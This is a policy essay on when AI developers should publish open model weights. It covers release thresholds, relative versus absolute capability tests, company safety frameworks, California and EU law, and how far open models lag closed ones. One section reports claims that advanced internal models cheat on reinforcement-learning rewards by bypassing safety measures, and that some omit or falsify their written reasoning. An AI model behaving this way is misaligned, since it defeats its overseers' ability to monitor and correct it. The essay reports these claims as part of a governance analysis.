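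OpenAI designed the test, ran it and decided what the results meant. In *Beyond the Binary*, which appeared a few days before gpt-oss, Özcan and colleagues proposed dividing these tasks among several groups. Access to a model would be tiered according to its risk and how well its developer had demonstrated its safety. The developer could share a capable model under suitable conditions but would withhold or restrict it if there were a credible threat of misuse. AI safety institutes and other experts would assess models and define the thresholds, and governments would turn the standards into policy and regulate use.

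Özcan and colleagues propose a heavier burden of proof than DeepSeek's policy does. They want developers to open advanced models only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be effectively mitigated, while DeepSeek requires a demonstrated margin only at L3. But their proposal exempts most small models. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times larger than others, and they argue that one rule should not cover them all.

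*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, proposes a way to keep some of the certainty that attracts people to an unconditional pledge. The leading American developers want protection from competition law so that they can cooperate against security threats. Those that accepted the protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. Software companies could then plan for regular releases, though a particular model might still fail its evaluation.

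### Publishing a model with fewer dangerous abilities

Instead of withholding a dangerous model, a developer can sometimes make it less dangerous and publish it. Actualno reports that Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced ability to help with cyberattacks. DeepSeek's policy allows the same approach when a model lacks a safety margin.

This differs from refusal training, which may leave the knowledge needed for an attack in the model, where users can recover it by removing the refusals. If the model never acquired the ability, there is nothing comparable to recover, although an attacker might be able to add it through further training. How long such reductions in ability last after publication therefore needs to be tested separately.

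Thinking Machines is studying whether developers can reduce dangerous abilities that depend on specialised knowledge, either by choosing training data carefully or by changing the model after its initial training. It calls this an open research question. Biology may be easier, because a developer can leave out documents about dangerous pathogens and still have a useful general assistant. Cyberattack skills overlap more with the skills customers want. A programmer who repairs software needs a model that understands how software can fail, so removing too much of that understanding would also hurt defenders. Without measurements from Alibaba and Tencent, it is impossible to say how much offensive ability they removed or how much useful ability was lost in the process.

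### A threshold that moves when a rival publishes

DeepSeek's levels are relative to what other developers have released. This makes them practical, because nobody knows exactly how capable a model must be before it becomes dangerous, but a developer can give two models the same test and see which does better. The levels also adjust automatically as the technology improves.

The adjustment is also a weakness. Suppose that in January the best open model scores 100 on a test of cyberattack skills and the best closed model scores 110. A model that scores 107 is L2. Then a rival publishes a model that scores 108, and by June the best closed model scores 118.

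| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model | 100 | 108 |
| Frontier | 110 | 118 |
| Level of a model that scores 107 | L2 | L1 |
| Level of a model that scores 112 | L3 | L2 |
| Models above a fixed threshold of 105 | Both | Both |

The model that scores 107 has the same capabilities in June as it had in January, but it has become L1 because a rival published a stronger model, possibly without any safety tests. DeepSeek would no longer need a red-line analysis or the committee's approval to publish it. The model that scores 112 has also moved down to L2, although no open model matches it. In January, DeepSeek would have had to show a safety margin before publishing that model, but in June it only has to meet the conditions for L2.

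With an absolute threshold at 105, both models would need the same safeguards in both months. The fixed comparison dates in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies have a similar purpose.

Supporters of relative thresholds can reply that the marginal risk has fallen. An attacker who wants a model with a score of 107 can now download one with a score of 108, so if DeepSeek withholds its model, legitimate users lose something useful while the attacker is barely hindered. The same reasoning appears in a company safety framework from August 2025 hosted by METR. One of its requirements for protecting unreleased weights applies only to models at least as capable as some open-weight model on the market, since a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one.

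This reply is correct when the two models are close substitutes, but models with equal scores may not be. The rival's model might need a rack of expensive chips while DeepSeek's runs on a laptop, or DeepSeek's might be much easier to fine-tune. Publishing DeepSeek's model would then let some attackers do things they could not do before. Thinking Machines checked Inkling for this kind of difference, and any developer that relies on a relative threshold needs to do the same.

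Small marginal risks can also add up. Suppose ten developers publish in turn, and each model adds 1 unit of risk to what was already available. If a total of 5 units is unacceptable, the fifth release reaches that level, yet the tenth developer can truthfully say that its own model adds only 1. DeepSeek's policy partly addresses this problem. 程 reports that DeepSeek's assessors must record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal contribution, and that DeepSeek will not release a model if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. But DeepSeek has not set a figure for the total risk at which it would stop.

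A developer could combine an absolute threshold with an assessment of marginal risk. It could require the full analysis for every model above a fixed score, then allow publication if equally usable models were already available. The model that scores 107 might still become public in June, but only after someone had examined it and defended the decision. Anthropic similarly requires its oversight bodies to approve such arguments.

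## Objections to thresholds and the replies

Supporters of openness think developers will use release thresholds to withhold useful models because of dangers that may never appear. Many people who worry about AI safety think developers will word the thresholds loosely, judge their own compliance and change the rules when a rival gets ahead.

### Uncertain dangers and certain costs

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a guest essay published in AI Frontiers in August 2025, describes OpenAI and Meta as settling into a habit of withholding their strongest models from open release. OpenAI had just released gpt-oss as an open model, partly because it was weaker than the company's closed models, and released the stronger GPT-5 as a closed model two days later. Meta had delayed its largest open model and cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable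 ones. If every developer did this, the public would get open models only after they had fallen behind the frontier.

The author measures the loss by how people already use open models. Developers had shared more than 160,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 38,000 of the French company Mistral's models. Without capable open models, businesses and public agencies would have to "rent their digital plows from a handful of companies".

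A writer in AI Frontiers considers the evidence of danger thin, noting that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* found wide disagreement about the likelihood of losing control of AI and left unresolved whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. The writer therefore wants restrictions only when the evidence of harm reaches a minimum level of confidence and no less burdensome measure would work. Such measures include having banks block suspicious payments and DNA suppliers control what they sell.

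But low confidence in an estimate doesn't make the risk low. In the earlier calculation, a dangerous model would do 30 units of harm. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that 4 per cent of its models are dangerous and that none are. If none are, testing before release leaves it 0.21 units per model worse off than releasing everything. If 4 per cent are, testing leaves it 0.61 units better off. The average gain from testing is 0.20, the same as if the developer knew that exactly 2 per cent were dangerous. The demand for confidence makes more sense if people tend to exaggerate unfamiliar dangers, because then their estimates should be lowered.

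Part of the essay is also out of date. In August 2025 the author could write that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra have since made it hard to call the cyber danger speculative. The evidence for the biological danger still comes from indirect tests.

The essay rejects "an absolutist commitment to open-sourcing everything". Its author would, if necessary, accept a law requiring frontier developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their decision. A release threshold would add a rule about which findings stop the release.

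### The alarm over GPT-2

People who think estimates of danger tend to be too high often cite GPT-2. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but withheld the full version because it feared misuse. Nolan (2025) recalls in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that many academic researchers found the fear overblown or disingenuous, and that some suspected a publicity stunt. The model was weak by later standards, and its longer texts often stopped making sense.

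OpenAI published larger versions in stages. In August it planned to publish the largest within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or misuse of the previous version could change this. It released the largest version in November. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people gave that version's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, so the last step made the text only slightly more credible. Another partner showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

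OpenAI and one of its former employees now disagree about how to interpret this history. The company's 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment* describes its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power. The post attributes this caution to OpenAI's old belief that artificial general intelligence would arrive in a sudden leap, so developers had to practice for it on harmless models. OpenAI now expects gradual progress, in which developers learn by releasing each system and watching how people use it.

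Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, took part in the GPT-2 discussions. He wrote on X that none of the caution depended on expecting a leap in AI capabilities. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, as the company now recommends. He worried that OpenAI's new account of the release would put the burden of proof on anyone who raises a concern, so that the company would "just keep shipping" unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

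The 2019 documents support Brundage's account of the method, since OpenAI based each stage of the release on what it had seen in the previous one. OpenAI described the method the same way in its 2024 comment to the US government. It could still be right that GPT-2 needed less caution than it got.

Even so, the episode is weak evidence against thresholds. The public went without a modestly useful model for nine months, and OpenAI then corrected the mistake, if it was one. Anyone who screens for a rare danger should expect false alarms. In the earlier illustration, 14 of every 15 models that fail the test are safe, but testing is still worthwhile if the fifteenth would do enough harm. Zvi Mowshowitz draws a similar lesson in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, where he thinks it would be very dangerous to conclude that OpenAI "looked silly" without understanding exactly why the decision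 was a mistake.

OpenAI also had no threshold in 2019. It worried about phishing emails and propaganda but hadn't said beforehand how good a model would have to be at producing them for OpenAI to withhold it. Critics who suspected a stunt therefore had no rule to check the decision against. False alarms do reduce public trust, but a developer that publishes its rule and test results can at least show that it didn't raise the alarm for attention.

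### Companies that profit from their own rules

The suspicion that withholding a model is a stunt is part of a wider complaint that the companies best placed to define "too dangerous" sell access to closed models. But these companies do not always benefit from caution. A closed developer earns nothing from the public on an unreleased model, so it benefits from a lenient threshold for hosted access. It also benefits from a strict threshold for releasing weights, which keeps free competitors away. Observers who suspect self-interest can look for a company that calls a capability manageable behind its own filters but too dangerous in weights released by others.

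Such a difference can be legitimate, because a downloaded copy comes without the filters. An outsider can determine whether it is legitimate only by testing the model with and without the filters and measuring how much they help. That is a reason to have someone other than the company that profits run the tests, which the AI Frontiers author and many safety critics could both accept. It is a poor reason for the unconditional pledge, under which even an independent tester's results would not affect the release.

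### Models that only staff can use

Withholding a model doesn't stop its developer from using it. If a threshold keeps the strongest models inside a few companies, their staff can use those models for research and business while everyone else waits, which is the concentration of power that Jeremy Howard fears.

In November 2026 several outlets, following an Axios article of 24 November, reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether their newest models should ever be released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies, who said that many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Some people want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others want the companies to stop training new ones.

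The headline calls the models "too powerful to ever release", which goes further than the article, since some of the sources think researchers can solve the problem. All the sources are anonymous, and Mills doesn't say how many hold each view. The widening gap her article describes is between what AI systems can do and how well people can control them. The gap between insiders and the public would follow if the companies kept their best models to themselves.

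The sources worry mostly about control. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and gets a reward for success. More capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, including by bypassing safety measures. Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes omit their reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

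Unreleased models are already useful to the people who have them. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. She also mentions a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models internal and outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which retells the Axios article, adds researchers' warning that internal use is risky too.

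Anthropic told Mills much the same, conceding half of the objection: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Developers have begun to extend their rules to internal models, as OpenAI did with its Critical level and Anthropic with its 14-day wait. Scripps News reports that Dario Amodei also wants the law to require stronger risk assessments for models that laboratories use internally.

These measures slow the insiders down and let others see what they have, but the insiders still have more power than everyone else. A pledge would reduce that difference further if it included a deadline, but it would also do serious harm if the employees are right. Publishing a model gives power to the people who download it only if they can control it, and they would have a model that its own developer had failed to control.

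### Vague promises that companies assess themselves

Safety critics have the opposite worry, that thresholds won't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. The most detailed evidence comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

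For each criterion, a company scored between 0 per cent for no mention and 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment. "We will" earned more than "we may consider". One researcher first assessed how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and another assessed governance, meaning who decides and who checks. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores for consistency. Risk identification, analysis, reduction and governance count equally towards the total.

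Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, scored 24 per cent, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20, Microsoft and Amazon 18 each, xAI and Nvidia 16 each, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. The researchers also calculated the score a company would get if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion.

| Area | Median company | Best existing provisions combined |
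|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

The low scores for analysis matter most for release decisions. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining its risk tolerance, the greatest chance and severity of harm it will accept. Companies used words like "severe" or "acceptable" risk, which two honest people could apply differently to the same model. The software company that wants to know whether Halden AI's next model will be available can't plan around such a rule.

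However, companies could copy much of their governance from one another right away. Only Anthropic had documented a position similar to a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

The scores don't measure how safe the companies are. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so a company with good habits scores badly if its document is short, and can score well on detailed promises it breaks. They also checked whether a company describes a process, not whether the process works. Their ranking puts Meta just above Google DeepMind, whereas two broader assessments put Google DeepMind ahead. SaferAI had helped G42 write the framework that came third. The criteria are deliberately demanding, since they draw on practices that other dangerous industries took decades to develop.

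One case in the study shows how easily a company can change its own rule. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version of August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds in cyber tests. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results.

Defenders of thresholds can accept nearly all of this and ask for better thresholds. A company that combined its competitors' best provisions would score almost three times the median, so companies could avoid much of the vagueness. Even a vague rule gives employees and reporters something to quote when a company ignores it. Stelling and colleagues, however, think the present frameworks work better for a company's own planning than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

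### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic got its leading score for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. On 24 February 2026 it replaced that version with 3.0, which no longer promised a pause if its safeguards fell short. Williams and Freund compare the two versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
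|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause development and release | No commitment to pause |
| Less careful rivals | Start with strict safeguards, relax them if a rival crosses a threshold without equivalent ones | Start with lighter safeguards, add stricter ones if rivals do or Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Theft of weights by states | Strong protection required for more capable models | The same protection recommended to the whole industry |
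| AI that automates research | Show that risks are acceptable once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Pursue published safety goals once AI doubles the pace of progress |
| Public reporting | System cards for individual models | Also an overall risk report every three to six months, and a list of non-binding goals |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but weakened its promises about future ones. Its main reason is that the danger depends on what every leading developer does. It argues that if it paused development to build safeguards while others carried on, less responsible companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, whose primer made the case for if-then commitments, led the revision.

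Anthropic gave a second reason that counts against thresholds in general. Under its old policy, the company judged whether its own models had crossed a threshold, and declaring that one had could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic acknowledged that this gave it an incentive not to declare a crossing, whereas supporters of openness fear that companies will interpret results too cautiously.

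The old promise was weaker than many people thought. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second widened this exception to cover any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic still gave the impression that its commitment was binding, failed to correct it, and lost some people's trust as a result.

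They reacted negatively at first, but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. They value the risk reports, which cover internal models that add significant risk and explain why the company decided to go ahead. They still see a loss, because breaking a promise to pause would have brought Anthropic public scrutiny and perhaps government action, and a report that finds the risk unacceptable and then justifies release will not cause the same reaction. Other companies may also copy the weaker promise without the reports.

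Anthropic has since tightened oversight slightly. In April, according to its list of changes, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Its pause in November shows that a company can stop without having promised to. But nobody outside Anthropic can insist that the pause last until the safeguards are ready, which the old promise seemed to offer.

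### Thresholds that fall with the competition

OpenAI has a similar exception. In 2024 it told the US government that it would not deploy a system with High or Critical risk unless safeguards brought the risk down to Medium, and it mentioned no exception for rivals' behaviour. In April 2025 it revised its Preparedness Framework and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

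OpenAI attached conditions to any such adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also judge whether adjusting meaningfully increased the overall risk of severe harm, proceed only if it did not, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than an unconditional right to follow competitors, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

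A company without a threshold can determine how careful its rivals must be if their rules let them lower their safeguards to just above the level of the least careful company. Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models, with safeguards that prevent 90, 80 and 20 per cent of the harm. The first two have thresholds with such a rule, and the third has no threshold. The first two may then lower their safeguards to 21 per cent. If the third company publishes its weights and users strip out every safeguard, the other two may go down to 1 per cent.

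A threshold that can fall this far is close to the unconditional pledge, because the model is released with almost no protection whatever the tests showed. But a company with a threshold still has to test the model and, under OpenAI's rule, admit publicly that it is lowering its standard. If it hosts the model, it can also tighten the safeguards again later. The pledge has one advantage over such a threshold, which is that nobody mistakes it for protection.

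Competition can also raise standards. Anthropic has committed to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. The same three companies could then move towards 90 per cent if strong safeguards are cheap enough. Mowshowitz doubts that this makes up for the race itself. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that Anthropic encourages its rivals to build superintelligence faster as well as more responsibly, and that its standards are "woefully inadequate".

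OpenAI's condition about overall risk could stop the slide if someone applied it strictly to all the companies together. A company that looks only at its own release will usually find that it adds little risk, just as each of the ten developers added only 1 unit.

### What the law adds

If companies lower their standards because they fear their rivals, a rule that binds all of them would remove that reason. California and the European Union have turned parts of these voluntary frameworks into legal duties.

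California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. After release, they must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Stelling and colleagues note that the frameworks must also cover internal use, which partly answers the objection about models that only staff can use.

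The law lets each developer decide which capabilities should stop a release. A developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons. Breaking the framework can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which Meta earns from advertising in a little over two minutes. What counts as a violation is also unclear. A company that promises to pause at a precise test score is easier to catch breaking its word than one that promises to take "appropriate" measures, so the law could encourage the vagueness that critics complain about.

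SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, since it counts letting others copy or modify a model as deploying it. An open-weight developer can comply, because the law requires publications and incident reports but not the power to recall a model. The revenue limit may matter more in practice. Liang Wenfeng expected DeepSeek to earn several hundred million dollars in 2026, so the company might not need a framework even if its models were large enough.

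The European rules go further. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. It can show compliance by signing the code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework and a report on each model's risks by the time of release. The Act exempts open-source models from some of the ordinary documentation, unless they pose a systemic risk.

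The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model and can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Since no order can recall published weights, the most important duties for open models are those that apply before release.

An AI Frontiers article objects that once an open model passes a limit based on computing power, its developer suddenly faces uncertain liability for what strangers do with it, whereas a closed developer can watch its users and block them. This is a fair objection to making developers liable for every misuse, but a weaker one to a duty to test, which the author is willing to accept and which costs an open developer about as much as a closed one.

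Williams and Freund argued in their comparison that if Anthropic faces a collective action problem, then by its own reasoning it should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei has since moved in that direction, and Scripps News reports that in November he repeated his call for mandatory tests. A law requiring them would address Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause, because competitors covered by the law could not get ahead by skipping the tests, though those outside its reach still could.

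## Does withholding a model help if others release theirs?

The value of withholding a model depends on how soon others will match it and whether they will publish theirs. Suppose Halden AI withholds the model that broke into the replica hospital network, and a rival publishes an equally capable one the same week. Attackers who can't download Halden's model will download the rival's, so Halden has prevented almost no harm. If the nearest rival needs another six months, hospitals have that time to prepare.

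Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks that time has largely run out. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren took them to believe that nobody could keep strong offensive capabilities limited to well-meaning users any longer. ORF Middle East, a think tank, argues that restrictions on American models have moved the frontier elsewhere without reducing attacks.

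Chinese laboratories lead in open-weight releases, but closed American models still showed the strongest hacking abilities in government tests in mid-2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when Z.AI released it, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed models. The Decoder reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 later overtook GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

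### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in months. They take the best open-weight model on a given day and find the last date when the best closed model was no better. Epoch AI, a research institute, does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it was released in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, had scored 153.5, so Kimi was at least five months behind if both scores are exact.

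Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results. It counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. By this generous standard, open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. The average lag rises to six months if the open model's main score has to be higher than the closed model's.

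Epoch thinks the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best ones, and the index leaves out any model that nobody outside the company has tested.

A general score may not reflect how dangerous a model is, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking separately. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, each model got five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks without human help. One attack requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

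GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. On the networks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such networks and because a model may get stuck for lack of long-term planning rather than hacking skill.

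AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from the four-month lag in hacking. The lag doesn't show how soon an open model could coach someone through making a biological weapon. It also doesn't predict when open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two newer results, one for hacking and one for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives another general estimate by comparing GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4.

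| Measurement | Date in 2026 | How far open models lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | May | 4 months (6 on the stricter standard) |
| yaroslavvb, general capability | June | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | July | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | July | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | September | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | October | 6 to 7 months |

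The tests differ too much to show a trend, and on some tasks open models may not lag behind closed ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November comparison by A Security, an Israeli company, in which models looked for flaws planted in web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of them in every run, more than any of five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. A Security ran every model inside the company's own hacking system, which may have narrowed the differences between them.

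These figures suggest how long restraint by the developer of the best closed model might make a difference. A developer of open models usually has closer rivals. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot had announced that it would release the weights of the stronger Kimi K3 at the end of July. Withholding GLM-5.2 would have delayed public access to its level of hacking ability by two months at most, unless Moonshot had also withheld Kimi K3.

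An open model can also add risk without being more capable than a closed one. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated from advertised prices that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A host also can't monitor downloaded copies of V4-Pro, so a developer claiming that its release adds no risk has to compare it with other open models.

### When rivals supply the benefit too

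In the earlier calculation, testing before release beat the pledge by 1.18 units per model when a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm. If attackers could do nine tenths of that harm with rivals' models anyway, releasing the model would add only 10 units, and the pledge would be better by 0.08 units per model.

This assumes that rivals' models help attackers but don't reduce the benefit of releasing the new one. Legitimate users can switch to those models too. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that Revolut, a British online bank, moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models, cutting its coding costs by 90 per cent. If one more developer had withheld a similar model, Revolut would have lost little. When rivals already supply nine tenths of both the benefit and the harm, testing is again the better policy.

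| Harm the release adds (H) | Benefit the release adds (B) | Advantage of testing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | +1.18 |
| 10 | 1 | −0.08 |
| 10 | 0.1 | +0.11 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

With the same error rates as before, testing is worthwhile if the added harm of a dangerous model is more than about 15 times the added benefit, plus 0.7 to cover the cost of the test. If rivals' releases would produce the same share of the harm as of the benefit, the pledge is better only when that share exceeds 99 per cent, and by then the decision hardly matters.

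The appeal to rivals therefore supports release only when a model adds a lot of benefit and little harm. For example, a small model might be the first to work well in a language that other developers have neglected, while being no better at hacking than models people can already download. Its developer should publish it, and a sensible release threshold would allow that without an unconditional pledge. But if a model is ordinary at office work and unusually good at breaking into networks, withholding it would prevent most of its harm, while rivals' models could still provide most of its benefit.

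Rivals may also take time to catch up. Suppose people would use a dangerous model for two years, with its harm and benefit spread evenly, and a rival releases an equivalent model after six months. Withholding then affects only the first quarter of both the harm and the benefit, so H is 25 and B is 0.25. Testing still comes out ahead by about 0.29. The real advantage is probably larger, because attacks do the most damage at the start, before anyone has prepared for them.

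### Why the least cautious developer decides

Rivals can release a dangerous model by mistake even if they are all trying to be careful. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people can each decide, on their own judgment, to take an action that affects everyone. The action happens as soon as the most optimistic person takes it, so it happens too often even if everyone means well. In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV and disagrees about whether to publish, and any one of them can publish without the others' agreement.

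Suppose five developers have built equally dangerous models, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging its own to be safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five get it right is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 per cent, which leaves a 41 per cent chance that at least one publishes. With ten developers, that rises to 65 per cent. To bring the risk from five developers down to 10 per cent, each would have to cut its error rate to about 2 per cent. If all five relied on the same flawed test, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the risk would be closer to 10 per cent.

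If one of the five has made the unconditional pledge, the chance of publication is 100 per cent, because that developer will publish even if it recognises the danger. The other four cannot prevent the release, however well they test. The pledge also weakens the case for restraint among them, because each can truthfully say that withholding its own model would achieve little.

Giving every developer a veto would cause the opposite mistake. If each wrongly fails a safe model 20 per cent of the time, as in the earlier calculation, at least one of the five would block a safe model 67 per cent of the time. A majority vote would let a dangerous model through less than 1 per cent of the time and block a safe one about 6 per cent of the time. But these figures again assume independent errors, and no existing body could enforce such a vote. Competition law may also prevent companies from agreeing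 among themselves to keep products off the market.

Developers can reduce the problem without a vote by treating each other's decisions as evidence. If four companies with similar models have held back, then before the fifth publishes, it should ask what they found. Their decisions are weaker evidence of danger if they profit from keeping the weights private.

The belief that someone else will publish can also be self-fulfilling. Five developers could each release a model they would otherwise have withheld, because each expected another to go first. A conditional promise avoids this. Halden could commit to withholding a dangerous model for as long as every developer with a comparable one does the same. The others would need a way to check that Halden was keeping its word, such as shared test results or outside inspectors.

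### What a few months of delay can buy

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. Delay does little for them unless they can work with the withheld model or receive a list of the flaws it has found. Anthropic gave selected organisations Mythos Preview for defensive work, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosed software flaws after the model appeared. The spike suggests that defenders were finding flaws faster, but it doesn't show whether users were installing the fixes. A post on the programming blog jyn.dev argues that AI can find and fix many flaws in the time available, and that the hard part is deploying the fixes.

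Suppose, to use an invented rate, that a fifth of the hospitals still exposed to a flaw install the repair each month.

| Length of delay | Hospitals still exposed |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | 89% |
| Four months | 41% |
| Seven months | 21% |
| One year | 7% |

Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while security partners tested it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That is enough time to warn the makers of widely used software, but too little for most of their customers to act. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI points out that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

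Security fixes also give attackers information. In October, Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. Once models with this ability are freely available, software makers have much less time to deliver a fix after revealing it. They could use a delay in a model's release to speed up their updates or to start keeping fixes private until the update ships. Either change would protect users against later models too.

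For biological weapons, a delay could give companies that make DNA to order time to improve how they screen orders for the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. A company that already screens orders could probably update its checks within a few months, but getting every supplier to screen would require laws in many countries, which usually take years. New vaccines and replacements for old hospital equipment can also take longer than the lags measured so far. Where defenders need years, a developer would have to keep the model behind hosted access for that long or publish a version without the dangerous ability.

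Delaying release helps more as a regular practice than when done once. If developers hold back the weights of every frontier model for six months and give defenders access in the meantime, defenders always have tools about six months ahead of those attackers can download. They lose that advantage if a rival releases its weights immediately.

### Whether one company's restraint spreads

A developer that holds back a model would gain more time if others followed its example. American companies began restricting their best hacking models in the spring of 2026, and several Chinese developers became more cautious over the following months.

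| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to selected organisations |
| August | Z.AI publishes GLM-5.3 after testing by security partners |
| October | Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro with weaker offensive abilities |
| 16 October | China's commerce ministry publishes draft export controls that cover AI |
| 4 November | Tencent releases Hy4, trained with limited data on hacking |
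| By mid-November | Alibaba presents its latest Qwen model without the weights |
| 3 December | DeepSeek publishes its conditions for releasing weights |

The order of events is compatible with delayed imitation. In August, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Chinese labs were moving ahead while some American ones slowed down. Z.AI had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws.

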